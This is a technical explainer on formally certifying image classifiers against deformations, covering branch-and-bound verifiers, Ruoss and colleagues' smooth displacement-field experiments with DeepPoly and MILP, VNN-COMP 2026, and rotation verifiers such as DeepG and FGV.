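More recent verifiers handle linear constraints without a general-purpose solver. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) presents one that uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into subproblems and computes bounds for each. For example, one subproblem may assume that a neuron's input is at most 0 and the other that it is at least 0. Each assumption becomes a linear inequality on the network's input, which the verifier uses to tighten bounds in any layer.

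For a single constraint, the method adds a multiple β ≥ 0 of it to the expression and takes the minimum over the whole box. In the harder toy network with γ = 0.25, the combined expression is

0.25 + 0.5h₁ − 0.25h₀ + β(h₀ − h₁ − 0.25).

The bracket is never positive for an admissible field, so adding it cannot raise the value. The minimum over the box is therefore a valid lower bound for every β. It is −0.125 for β = 0, 0.0625 for β = 0.25 and 0 for β = 0.5. The best β is always 0 or a value that makes one of the coefficients 0, so the program only has to sort a short list of values. Here the best β is 0.25, which gives the same bound of 0.0625 as before.

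Zhou and colleagues call this complete clipping. When there are several constraints, they adjust one multiplier at a time. On a network from ACAS Xu, a benchmark based on aircraft collision avoidance, their program took 0.0028 seconds per call on a graphics processor, while the commercial solver Gurobi took about 2.5 seconds. The mean error in the bounds was 0.00085.

A second technique, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all points satisfying a constraint. Like the pixel intervals, it cannot use a flow limit at the start, because every value of h₀ between −0.5 and 0.5 is possible if h₁ has the same value. But once a verifier has split the problem and assumed that h₁ ≤ 0, relaxed clipping can lower the upper limit for h₀ to 0.25.

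Adjusting one multiplier at a time can also fail on chains of neighbours. Suppose three pixels in a row have displacements h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the expression to minimise is h₃ − h₁. Together, the two flow constraints imply that h₃ − h₁ ≥ −2γ. But adding either constraint alone replaces h₁ or h₃ with h₂ in the expression, which does not improve the bound.

With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the procedure starts at a bound of −1 and stays there, although the correct minimum is −0.2. Adding the implied constraint h₁ − h₃ ≤ 0.2 would close this gap, but a 28 by 28 image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Expressions in real networks usually involve the middle pixels too, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

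According to Zhou and colleagues, complete clipping has difficulty when large hidden layers have many unstable neurons and the constraints are sparse. Flow constraints are very sparse because each involves only two displacements. The method's memory use also grows with the number of constraints, and a smoothness limit on an MNIST image adds thousands of them.

*The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, by Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), offers a method better suited to this structure. The method represents sets of inputs with conditions of the form xᵢ − xⱼ ≤ c. The flow limit has this form, and so does the displacement limit if one compares each displacement with a variable fixed at 0.

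Minimising a linear expression under such conditions is equivalent to the minimum-cost flow problem, which is to find the cheapest way to send goods through a network. "Flow" here refers to the goods, not to the displacement field. Bak and colleagues cite a claim that a specialised algorithm solves this problem 200 to 300 times faster than the simplex method, the usual algorithm for linear programs. Replacing each pixel with the plane that the sign of its coefficient requires separates the horizontal and vertical displacements of an MNIST image into two such problems with 784 variables each. Bak and colleagues tested their method only on ACAS Xu networks.

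Two papers use related ideas. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) splits the input space along arbitrary flat surfaces instead of one input at a time. This method could split on the difference between the displacements of two neighbouring pixels. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) can optionally keep relations between pairs of neurons in the hidden layers, whereas DeepPoly with a flow limit uses pairwise conditions only at the input.

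No published work appears to test any of these methods on flow constraints. Zhou and colleagues' experiments cover changes in pixel values and control systems, but not displacement fields. Most recent verifiers for geometric changes handle transformations with a few parameters. For example, *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes of camera position and angle.

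## The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments on smooth and non-smooth fields

Ruoss and colleagues tested their method on 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they used DeepPoly and MILP to try to prove that no displacement field within the limits δ and γ changes the label. They succeeded for 0% to 99% of the images, depending on the limits, the network and the verifier.

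### The networks

All six networks were trained to resist altered images, so the results do not apply to networks trained without this. The neuron counts in the table, except the ResNet's, come from the program's documentation.

| Network | Images | Neurons | Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall PGD | MNIST | 3,604 | Attacks with displacement fields, δ = 0.5 | 97.53% |
| ConvSmall DiffAI | MNIST | 3,604 | DiffAI, brightness changes up to 0.3 | 94.52% |
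| ConvBig DiffAI | MNIST | 48,064 | DiffAI, brightness changes up to 0.3 | 97.03% |
| ConvSmall DiffAI | CIFAR-10 | 4,852 | DiffAI, brightness changes up to 8/255 | 42.60% |
| ConvMed DiffAI | CIFAR-10 | 7,144 | DiffAI, brightness changes up to 8/255 | 43.57% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 108,000 | Another provable defence | 27.70% |

DiffAI is a training method that uses abstract interpretation. It encloses all altered versions of a training image in a simple shape, passes the shape through the network, and adjusts the network until the whole output shape gives the right label. PGD training, by contrast, corrects the network only on the altered images that an attack finds.

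The experiments ran on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Ruoss and colleagues limited MILP to five minutes, or ten for the ResNet.

### Certification rates

The table gives the certification rates in per cent under the T∞ norm. The first number in each cell is for DeepPoly and the second is for MILP.

| Network | δ | γ = ∞ | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall PGD | 0.3 | 51 / 97 | 78 / 98 | 91 / 99 | 92 / 98 |
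| MNIST ConvSmall PGD | 0.4 | 6 / 89 | 40 / 91 | 75 / 98 | 77 / 99 |
| MNIST ConvSmall PGD | 0.5 | 0 / 76 | 7 / 85 | 32 / 88 | 35 / 89 |
| MNIST ConvSmall DiffAI | 0.3 | 90 / 91 | 90 / 92 | 91 / 95 | 92 / 95 |
| MNIST ConvSmall DiffAI | 0.4 | 74 / 76 | 75 / 84 | 77 / 92 | 77 / 92 |
| MNIST ConvSmall DiffAI | 0.5 | 40 / 50 | 44 / 69 | 44 / 91 | 44 / 92 |
| MNIST ConvBig DiffAI | 0.3 | 90 / 91 | 90 / 94 | 91 / 95 | 91 / 95 |
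| MNIST ConvBig DiffAI | 0.4 | 78 / 84 | 78 / 90 | 78 / 90 | 78 / 92 |
| MNIST ConvBig DiffAI | 0.5 | 36 / 62 | 37 / 79 | 37 / 89 | 37 / 90 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall DiffAI | 0.3 | 40 / 47 | 45 / 56 | 50 / 70 | 53 / 71 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall DiffAI | 0.4 | 31 / 38 | 32 / 46 | 35 / 67 | 37 / 69 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall DiffAI | 0.5 | 20 / 32 | 23 / 47 | 27 / 53 | 27 / 53 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvMed DiffAI | 0.3 | 51 / 56 | 53 / 60 | 57 / 70 | 58 / 73 |
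| CIFAR-10 ConvMed DiffAI | 0.4 | 36 / 42 | 37 / 51 | 43 / 57 | 43 / 58 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvMed DiffAI | 0.5 | 29 / 34 | 30 / 42 | 31 / 47 | 33 / 48 |

Ruoss and colleagues emphasise two increases in certification rate at δ = 0.4. On the MNIST network ConvSmall PGD, DeepPoly's rate rises from 6% without a smoothness limit to 77% with γ = 0.001. On the CIFAR-10 network ConvSmall DiffAI, the MILP rate rises from 38% to 69%.

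The training method strongly affects how well DeepPoly works. On MNIST, with δ = 0.4 and no smoothness limit, MILP certifies 89% of images for the PGD network, more than for either DiffAI network. DeepPoly certifies only 6% for the same PGD network, but it comes within 2 percentage points of MILP on one DiffAI network and within 6 on the other. The PGD network is robust, but DeepPoly's approximations can rarely prove it. DiffAI training favours networks for which such proofs succeed.

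### Where the gains come from

Reducing γ removes fields from the set that the certificate has to cover, but leaves the network unchanged. A higher rate at γ = 0.001 therefore means that more images are certified, but with a weaker guarantee. A certificate for γ = ∞ also covers every smaller γ, but the reverse does not necessarily hold.

Some of the gain from the smoothness constraints only makes up for DeepPoly's imprecision, as in the toy network. At δ = 0.4, MILP certifies 89% of the images for the PGD network without any smoothness limit, and DeepPoly certifies 77% at γ = 0.001. Since MILP leaves only 11% uncertified, at least 66% of the images are both certified by DeepPoly at γ = 0.001 and robust to every field with δ = 0.4, smooth or not.

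For the MNIST network ConvSmall DiffAI without a smoothness limit, MILP took at most 1.9 seconds per image on average. That is 190 seconds for 100 images, less than the five-minute time limit for a single run, so no run can have reached the limit. The pixel intervals are exact for greyscale images, so the MILP rates of 91%, 76% and 50% are the true shares of robust images, apart from rounding errors, and a better verifier could not raise them.

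At δ = 0.5, MILP certifies 69% of the images for this network with γ = 0.1 and 92% with γ = 0.001. Therefore, for at least 19% of the images, some field with δ = 0.5 fools the network, but no field that also satisfies γ = 0.1 does. For γ = 0.001, the figure is at least 42%.

The same running times help determine whether an adversarial field exists for the handwritten digit on which an attack found none and MILP found no certificate. Ruoss and colleagues used this network and δ = 0.3 for that example. If the digit was one of the 100 test images, its MILP run finished within the time limit, so an adversarial field must exist.

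For CIFAR-10, the rise from 38% to 69% may reflect both a smaller set of fields and a closer description of the possible colours. One cannot separate the two effects, because MILP is not exact for colour images even without a smoothness limit, and the longer running times mean that many runs may not have finished.

### How far the smoothness limit reaches

The smoothness limit no longer restricts two pixels k steps apart once kγ reaches 2δ. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, this happens at ten steps. One side of a digit can then move half a pixel left while the other side moves half a pixel right, as long as the displacement changes gradually in between.

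The table shows what each γ allows in a 28 by 28 image with δ = 0.5. The last column gives the largest rotation about the centre that both limits permit.

| γ | Steps at which the limit stops mattering | Largest difference between opposite corners | Largest rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 pixel | 2.1° |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.54 pixel | 0.57° |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.054 pixel | 0.057° |

Opposite corners are 54 steps apart, so for γ = 0.01 and 0.001 the limit restricts every pair of pixels in the image. For γ = 0.001, no vector differs from the one at the centre by more than 0.028 pixels in either coordinate. Each of these fields is a translation plus a remainder that can change a pixel's colour by at most about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1.

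This explains why no rate in the table rises by more than 3 points when γ falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Most of the deformation still allowed at γ = 0.01 is translation, which satisfies the smoothness constraint for every γ. A smaller γ therefore will not help if a half-pixel shift changes the label, or if the verifier cannot prove that it doesn't.

The rates at γ = 0.001 are therefore close to the rates for translations of up to δ pixels. This guarantee is much narrower than the term "smooth deformations" suggests, because a translation has only two parameters. The rates at γ = 0.1 are more informative about bending and local stretching. DeepPoly's rates on the PGD network are 27, 34 and 7 points higher there than at γ = ∞, but its rates on the other networks are at most 5 points higher. MILP's rates are between 1 and 19 points higher.

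DeepPoly's certification rate stays low on some networks even when the fields are smooth. For ConvBig DiffAI with δ = 0.5, it rises only from 36% to 37% as γ falls from ∞ to 0.001, while the MILP rate rises from 62% to 90%. Both verifiers use the same pixel intervals, planes and flow constraints, so the 53-point gap at γ = 0.001 must come from how DeepPoly treats the network, including its approximate ReLUs.

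### Other norms

Ruoss and colleagues also compared the three norms on the MNIST network ConvSmall DiffAI, without a smoothness limit. Each cell again gives the DeepPoly rate, then the MILP rate.

| Norm | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 96 / 97 | 75 / 79 | 23 / 43 | 4 / 21 |
| T₂ | 95 / 95 | 70 / 74 | 13 / 33 | 2 / 13 |
| T∞ | 90 / 91 | 40 / 50 | 2 / 15 | 1 / 5 |

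The rates fall from T₁ to T∞, as expected, because each norm allows more fields than the one before. The gap is surprisingly large, with a MILP rate at δ = 0.5 of 79% under T₁ and 50% under T∞. At this δ, T∞ lets a pixel move half a pixel along both axes at once, which is 0.71 of a pixel in a straight line.

The rates also fall steeply as δ increases. Under T∞, MILP certifies 91% of the images at δ = 0.3 but only 5% at δ = 0.9. So even for a network with provable training, certificates against arbitrary fields cover displacements well under one pixel. ADef needed a mean displacement of more than one pixel to fool its MNIST networks, but those were different networks and ADef does not always find the smallest field.

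### Joint bounds and a larger network

The k-ReLU verifier lies between DeepPoly and MILP in precision. DeepPoly bounds each ReLU separately, whereas k-ReLU bounds small groups of ReLUs together, which keeps some of the dependencies between them. For the MNIST network ConvSmall PGD with δ = 0.4, k-ReLU's certification rate rose from 24% without a smoothness limit to 51% with γ = 0.1. DeepPoly's rates were 6% and 40%, and MILP's were 89% and 91%.

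On this network there was little reason to use k-ReLU. It took 176 and 285 seconds per image, compared with 49 and 71 seconds for MILP, which certified far more images.

The ResNet was the largest network in the experiments. With δ = 0.4, the smoothness limit γ = 0.1 raised DeepPoly's certification rate from 72% to 76% and the MILP rate from 87% to 89%. These rates are much higher than those of the other CIFAR-10 networks, although the ResNet has at least 15 times as many neurons. This is probably because the ResNet was trained with a provable defence, but that training also left it with an accuracy of only 27.70%.

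### Running times

Under T∞ and without a smoothness limit, DeepPoly takes at most one second per image on the ConvSmall and ConvMed networks. The flow constraints add many linear programs, which raise the mean time on the CIFAR-10 network ConvSmall DiffAI from at most 0.6 seconds to between 93 and 201 seconds. The table shows the mean times in seconds for δ = 0.4.

| Network | DeepPoly, γ = ∞ | DeepPoly, γ = 0.1 | MILP, γ = ∞ | MILP, γ = 0.1 |
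|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall PGD | 0.8 | 9.4 | 48.6 | 71.3 |
| MNIST ConvSmall DiffAI | 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 15.9 |
| MNIST ConvBig DiffAI | 19.8 | 65.1 | 275.5 | 261.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall DiffAI | 0.2 | 94.7 | 59.1 | 363.3 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvMed DiffAI | 0.6 | 86.2 | 153.4 | 333.9 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 77 | 394 | 446 | 1,168 |

For ConvBig, MILP was slightly faster with the smoothness limit than without it. Tighter bounds leave fewer ReLUs that need a binary variable, which can save more time than the extra constraints add.

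The choice of norm also affects the running time. With γ = ∞, DeepPoly took 0.1 seconds per image under T₁ and T∞ but 2.6 to 4.3 seconds under T₂. The network and verifier were the same, so the difference probably comes from solving degree-four equations for the pixel intervals. The stated maximum of 0.02 seconds for computing the intervals is therefore unlikely to apply to T₂.

Ruoss and colleagues did not certify any ImageNet networks. Fitting the planes takes minutes for ImageNet's large images, but they saw the lack of suitable networks as the main obstacle. Normally trained ImageNet networks were not provably robust, and adversarially trained ones had very low accuracy.

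### Which images the percentages count

The CIFAR-10 network ConvSmall DiffAI classifies 42.60% of test images correctly, yet its certification rate with MILP is 69%. The rate could hardly exceed 43% if it counted all 100 random images and a certificate required the correct label.

A common convention is to count only images that the network classifies correctly. The *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, includes the program from these experiments. According to its documentation, the program first checks whether the network classifies an image correctly. For brightness changes, it then prints the number of robust images divided by the number of correctly classified ones.

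But the published percentages do not fit this convention if the program started from 100 random images. The MILP rates for this network include 69%, 70% and 71%, which must come from three different numbers of certified images. The highest and lowest of these numbers differ by at least 2, but the rates differ by less than 3 percentage points, even allowing for rounding, so the total must be at least 67. The network would be expected to classify about 43 of 100 random images correctly, and 67 would be almost five standard deviations above that.

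The two remaining explanations are that Ruoss and colleagues drew the 100 images from those the network classifies correctly, or that they counted every image whose predicted label provably stays the same, whether or not it is right. The program checks for correct classification, which favours the first explanation, but they describe the images as a random subset of the test set, which favours the second.

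The difference matters because a constant label can be wrong. A network that labels every image "cat" would have a certification rate of 100% under the second convention and an accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10. A better measure is certified accuracy, the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly.

The table's values for MILP with δ = 0.4 are estimates, calculated by multiplying the certification rate by the test accuracy. They are not published results.

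| Network | Test accuracy | Estimated certified accuracy, γ = ∞ | Estimated certified accuracy, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall PGD | 97.53% | 87% | 89% |
| MNIST ConvSmall DiffAI | 94.52% | 72% | 79% |
| MNIST ConvBig DiffAI | 97.03% | 82% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall DiffAI | 42.60% | 16% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvMed DiffAI | 43.57% | 18% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 27.70% | 24% | 25% |

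The estimate is reasonable under the first explanation. Under the second, it relies on the assumption that robustness is equally common among correctly and wrongly classified images, which may be false. For the rate of 69%, the estimate is 29%, but under the second explanation the actual value could be anywhere from about 12% to 43%.

For comparison, the documentation reports results for a ResNet with the same kind of training, which may be the same network. The ResNet classified 289 of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. PRIMA, a later verifier that also bounds ReLUs in groups, certified 249 of those 289 for brightness changes of up to 8/255, which is 86% of the correctly classified images and 24.9% of all 1,000.

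### Sampling error and unfinished runs

A certification rate of 69% on 100 test images has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the rate over the whole test set could plausibly be from 60% to 78%. The gap of a few points between the two small CIFAR-10 networks is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust than the other.

Comparisons between rates for the same network and verifier are more reliable, provided the images are also the same. A rise of 31 points is then far too large to be chance. A rise of 1 point means that the verifier certified one more image, and such images could make up anywhere from almost 0% to about 5% of the whole test set.

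A few entries are out of order. For example, for the MNIST network ConvSmall PGD with δ = 0.3, the MILP rate falls from 99% to 98% when γ falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The most likely cause is the time limit, since the mean time rose from 60 to 97 seconds. The drop cannot be a real loss of robustness, because lowering γ only removes fields, and it cannot come from the planes, because they depend on δ, not γ.

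For the CIFAR-10 network ConvSmall DiffAI with γ = 0.1, the MILP rate rises from 46% to 47% when δ rises from 0.4 to 0.5. This could also be due to unfinished runs or to the planes, which the program refits for each δ.

On CIFAR-10, several mean MILP times are above 300 seconds, and one is 469.5 seconds, so the five-minute limit does not apply to the whole calculation for an image. The limit may exclude the time for computing the neuron bounds, or it may apply separately to each rival label. Ruoss and colleagues do not report how many runs reached the limit. They also give no attack results for the same images, so for most entries it is unknown what share of the images without a certificate are robust.

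### General verifiers in 2026

The verifiers in these experiments are old. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 current verifiers on 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

Like DeepPoly, α,β-CROWN bounds neurons with linear expressions, but it adjusts the bounds by gradient ascent instead of fixing each ReLU's lower line in advance. In the harder version of the toy network, changing one ReLU's lower line was enough to certify the label. α,β-CROWN also splits difficult problems into cases and runs its calculations on graphics processors. A deliberately simple competitor that adjusts its bounds in the same way but does no splitting settled 1,551 problems.

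The runner-up, Vibecheck, came within 3% of the winner's score in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so a certificate's reliability still depends on the quality of the software.

Networks with provable robustness have improved as well. For brightness changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one network from a 2026 benchmark has an accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%, compared with 28.9% and 24.9% for the ResNet in ETH Zurich's documentation. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 1.34% of 10,000 test images undecided for the newer network. For a wider network and changes of up to 2/255, it left 14.33% undecided.

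None of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains displacement fields. The other seven have no description yet, but their names do not suggest image deformations. One of the two closest benchmarks puts a generative network that produces sheared digits in front of an MNIST classifier, so it covers only the deformations that this network can produce. The other, MetaRoom, concerns tiny camera movements, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres. It gives each pixel value a separate range, which ignores how pixel values depend on each other, as the box for γ = ∞ does.

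The competition's file format may partly explain this gap. Until 2026 the format could not express linear relations between inputs, and a flow limit consists of thousands of them. The new version can express them, and every benchmark in the main track already uses both versions.

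## Rotation, scaling and shear: DeepG and its successors

Rotating, scaling or shearing a picture also moves every pixel along its own displacement vector, but a single number determines all the vectors. To certify rotations of an MNIST digit, a verifier has to cover a range of angles instead of 1,568 separate displacement coordinates. These deformations are always smooth, because no part of the picture can move independently of the rest.

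### The δ and γ of a rotation

Let (x, y) be a pixel's position relative to the centre of the image. Cohen and colleagues list the points in the original image that the pixel's colour comes from.

| Transformation | Source point |
|---|---|
| Rotation by θ | (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ) |
| Scaling by a factor λ | (x/λ, y/λ) |
| Shear by m | (x − my, y) |

Subtracting (x, y) gives the displacement vector. For a rotation it is

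τ(x, y) = (y sin θ − x(1 − cos θ), −x sin θ − y(1 − cos θ)).

Everywhere in the picture, moving one pixel along the first axis changes this vector by (−(1 − cos θ), −sin θ), and moving one pixel along the second changes it by (sin θ, −(1 − cos θ)). For angles up to 90°, |sin θ| is at least 1 − cos θ, so a rotation has a flow of exactly |sin θ|.

The displacement is largest at the corners. If a corner lies c pixels from the centre along each axis, the T∞ norm of the field is c(|sin θ| + 1 − cos θ). The table gives both numbers for a 28 by 28 image, where c is 13.5, ignoring border effects.

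| Deformation | Smallest δ (T∞) | Smallest γ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 0.48 | 0.035 |
| Rotation by 5° | 1.23 | 0.087 |
| Rotation by 30° | 8.56 | 0.5 |
| Enlargement by 5% | 0.64 | 0.048 |
| Shear by 2% | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Translation by 2 pixels | 2 | 0 |

Ruoss and colleagues give two reasons why their method cannot handle sizeable rotations. The first is that pixels far from the centre move a long way. This is correct, and it limits rotations to about 2° when δ = 0.5. The second is that even a small rotation needs a large γ because of a singularity at its centre. The formula does not support this. The displacement vectors on opposite sides of the centre point in opposite directions, but they are very short. In a rotation by 5°, the vectors of neighbouring pixels in a row differ by 0.087 in one coordinate, both at the centre and at the edge of the picture. Even γ = 0.1 allows rotations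 up to 5.7°.

A rotation by 30° still needs its own method. With δ = 8.56, a pixel can take its colour from anywhere in a square 17 pixels wide, so most pixels near the strokes of a digit could be either black or white. The pixel intervals would give the verifier almost no information, and a plane fitted over such a large square would give little more. Nearly all the fields in this set are also not rotations.

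### DeepG's three steps

The first verifiers for rotation applied interval arithmetic to each operation in turn, from the sine and cosine to the interpolation. Every operation made the interval a little wider than necessary, and the excess built up. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepG, a program that bounds the whole calculation at once.

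Suppose f(θ) is the colour of one pixel after a rotation by θ. DeepG looks for a line b + wθ that stays at or below f over the whole range of angles and has the smallest average gap,

(1/V) ∫ [f(θ) − (b + wθ)] dθ,

where V is the length of the range. It finds an upper line in the same way. If the deformation has several parameters, such as an angle and a scaling factor, the lines become planes. These resemble the planes for free fields, except that all pixels share the same parameters.

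The integral is hard to handle directly, so DeepG first evaluates f at randomly chosen angles. A linear program then finds the line that lies at or below f at all of these angles and has the smallest average gap to f across them.

Between the sampled angles, the line may rise above f. The second step bounds this excess using a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the excess can change with θ. Over a small piece of the range, the excess is at most its value at the midpoint plus L times half the piece's width. DeepG keeps splitting the piece with the highest bound until that bound is within a chosen tolerance ε of the highest excess it has found.

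The last step shifts the lower line down by the resulting bound and the upper line up by its own bound. Although the lines were chosen using only sampled angles, they are then sound for every angle in the range because the bounds are computed from the Lipschitz constant.

To find L, DeepG bounds the derivative with interval arithmetic. If the derivative keeps the same sign over a piece, the largest excess lies at one end, so DeepG only has to check that end. Balunović and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the average gap is very likely to be within about ε of the smallest possible gap.

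### One pixel under a small rotation

Consider a pixel 10 steps to the right of the centre, in a picture where each row has a single colour. The pixel's own row is black (0), the row on one side is white (1) and the row on the other side is grey (0.4). The angle runs from −0.05 to 0.05 radians, or about 2.9° each way. For angles this small, the source point moves about 10θ rows. Positive angles move it towards the white row and negative angles towards the grey one, so

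f(θ) = 10θ for θ ≥ 0 and f(θ) = −4θ for θ ≤ 0.

The graph is a lopsided V with its lowest point at 0. Suppose DeepG samples the angles −0.04, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, where the colours are 0.16, 0.08, 0.2 and 0.4. The best lower line for these four points is 0.14 + 3θ, which passes through the middle two and lies below the other two. But at θ = 0 the line is at 0.14 and the pixel is black (0), so the line is not a valid lower bound.

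The excess of the line over the colour is 0.14 − 7|θ|, so L is 7. If the program treats the whole range as one piece, the bound on the excess is 0.14 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.49. With 35 equal pieces, each has a half-width of about 0.0014, and the bound falls to 0.15, compared with a true maximum of 0.14. Shifting the line down by 0.15 gives the sound lower bound −0.01 + 3θ.

The upper line through the samples is 0.28 + 3θ. It is too low by 0.07 at both ends of the range, and the correction raises it to 0.35 + 3θ. The pixel therefore satisfies

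−0.01 + 3θ ≤ f(θ) ≤ 0.35 + 3θ.

These lines are 0.36 apart, whereas the pixel's interval, from 0 to 0.5, is 0.5 wide. The lines help more when several pixels are involved. A pixel 10 steps to the left of the centre moves the opposite way, so its upper line is 0.35 − 3θ. Adding the two upper lines cancels the angle and shows that the two pixel values total at most 0.7, which is the true maximum, whereas the intervals allow a total of 1.

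DeepPoly can use this connection without extra smoothness conditions. After backsubstitution, it replaces each pixel with one of that pixel's lines. This leaves a linear expression in θ alone, whose minimum is at one end of θ's range.

### Splitting the range of angles

If the verifier treats negative and positive angles separately, the V becomes two straight lines. The colour is exactly −4θ for negative angles and 10θ for positive ones, so the gap shrinks to the tolerance. The verifier certifies the label for the whole range if it succeeds on every piece.

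Other pixels have kinks at other angles, because a kink occurs wherever a source point crosses a grid line. Under a rotation from −30° to 30°, a pixel 10 steps from the centre takes its colour from points along an arc about 10 pixels long. No single line can follow all the colour changes along that arc. Splitting the range into ten pieces of 6° limits the source point's movement to about one pixel per piece.

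Splitting the parameter ranges takes time because the verifier has to run once for each piece. With four parameters, splitting each range into ten parts requires 10,000 runs, so the method is practical only for deformations with few parameters.

### DeepG's results in 2019

Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on 100 images for each deformation and calculated the percentages in the table only from those that the network classified correctly. They trained a separate network for each row of the table, using randomly transformed images and PGD attacks on the colours.

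| Deformation, up to | Images | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 30° | MNIST | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| Translation by 2 pixels in each direction | MNIST | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Rotation by 10° | CIFAR-10 | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| Rotation by 2° with shear by 2% | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 54.2% |

They also tested whether better rules for the individual operations would be enough, by giving DeepPoly special rules for the additions and multiplications in a transformation. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, this method certified 14% of the images, compared with 90% for DeepG and none for intervals.

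The tolerance mattered more than the number of samples. In a test with rotations up to 2° and scaling up to 5%, DeepG certified 54.8% of the images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01 raised the rate to 96.5% and took only 0.1 seconds longer. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, the rate was 98.2%, but computing the lines took 46.1 seconds instead of 1.2.

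The training method also had a large effect on how many images DeepG could certify. For translations of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, it certified 12% for a normally trained network, 46.5% after training on randomly shifted images, 20.2% after PGD training and 77% after both. Random shifts made the network more robust to translation. PGD training made it less sensitive to small changes in colour, which probably helped because the gap between the two lines acts on the network like noise.

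On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, DeepG certified 91.1% of the images for rotations up to 2°, compared with 1.3% using intervals. Computing the lines took 25 seconds per image on average, and the network verifier took 528 seconds.

These were the best results of their time, but later programs have overtaken them.

### FGV and certified training

In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) returned to intervals and made them very fast to compute. Their program, the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), cuts the range of angles into very small pieces. For each piece, it computes ranges for every pixel's source points and interpolation weights. It then multiplies the weights by the colours, adds up the results, and passes the resulting intervals through the network.

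The source points and weights depend on the angle but not on the image, so FGV computes them once for a whole batch of images. Typically, more than 99% of the weights are 0, and FGV stores only the nonzero ones. A GPU can process all pixels in parallel.

Intervals lose information that DeepG keeps. Suppose a source point lies between 0.20 and 0.21 of the way from one row to the next. The first row's weight is then between 0.79 and 0.80, and the second row's is between 0.20 and 0.21. If both rows are white, interval arithmetic gives a colour between 0.99 and 1.01, although the true colour is always 1. The error shrinks with the size of the piece, so FGV compensates by using more pieces.

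FGV is fast enough to run during training. For each batch of training images, the program picks a random angle θ and minimises

κ · ℓ(outputs for the picture rotated by θ) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case outputs for all angles from θ − ν to θ + ν),

where ℓ measures how badly the outputs fit the correct label. The worst case combines the lower bound for the correct label with the upper bounds for all the others. The number ν sets the size of the piece, and κ sets how much ordinary accuracy counts. Because the angle changes from batch to batch, the network gradually becomes easier to certify over the whole range. Yang and colleagues call this certified geometric training, or CGT.

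For rotations up to 30° on MNIST, FGV certified 94.2% of all 10,000 test images on a network trained with CGT, taking 0.00045 seconds per image. DeepG certified 86 of 100 images on a network trained in DeepG's way, taking 19.12 seconds per image. The reported speedup of more than 42,000 times therefore compares verifiers running on different networks, and the CGT network was trained to suit FGV. On CIFAR-10, the speedups were between 60 and 168 times.

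The method also works for networks that output a number instead of a label. Yang and colleagues used CGT to train a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a picture of the road. For rotations of the picture up to 2°, its certified mean error was 8.05°. An ordinary network's was 97.56°, because the proof could not rule out almost any steering angle. The CGT network's error on unrotated pictures was also slightly lower, at 5.36° compared with 6.07°.

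### Several lines for each pixel

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, bound each pixel's value more tightly by using several lower lines and several upper lines. At each angle, the lower bound is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines. As in DeepG, they fit the lines to samples and correct them with a Lipschitz constant.

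In the example with the black row, the lower lines −4θ and 10θ reproduce the V exactly. A second upper line would not help, since the first already touches the V at both ends. The area between the bounds is therefore about half as large as with the best single lines. Batten and colleagues likewise report that their method works best when the colour curve has one sharp corner. If the curve goes up and down many times, the extra lines are nearly parallel.

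The verifier runs only once on the whole range, whereas splitting the range requires a run for each piece. However, DeepPoly accepts only one lower and one upper line, so Batten and colleagues used Venus, a MILP-based verifier.

Without splitting the range, they certified 48% of 50 MNIST images on a convolutional network for rotations up to 10°, compared with 20% using single lines. For one set of translations, the rate rose from 0% to 32%. On a small two-layer network, the gain for rotation was only 2 percentage points.

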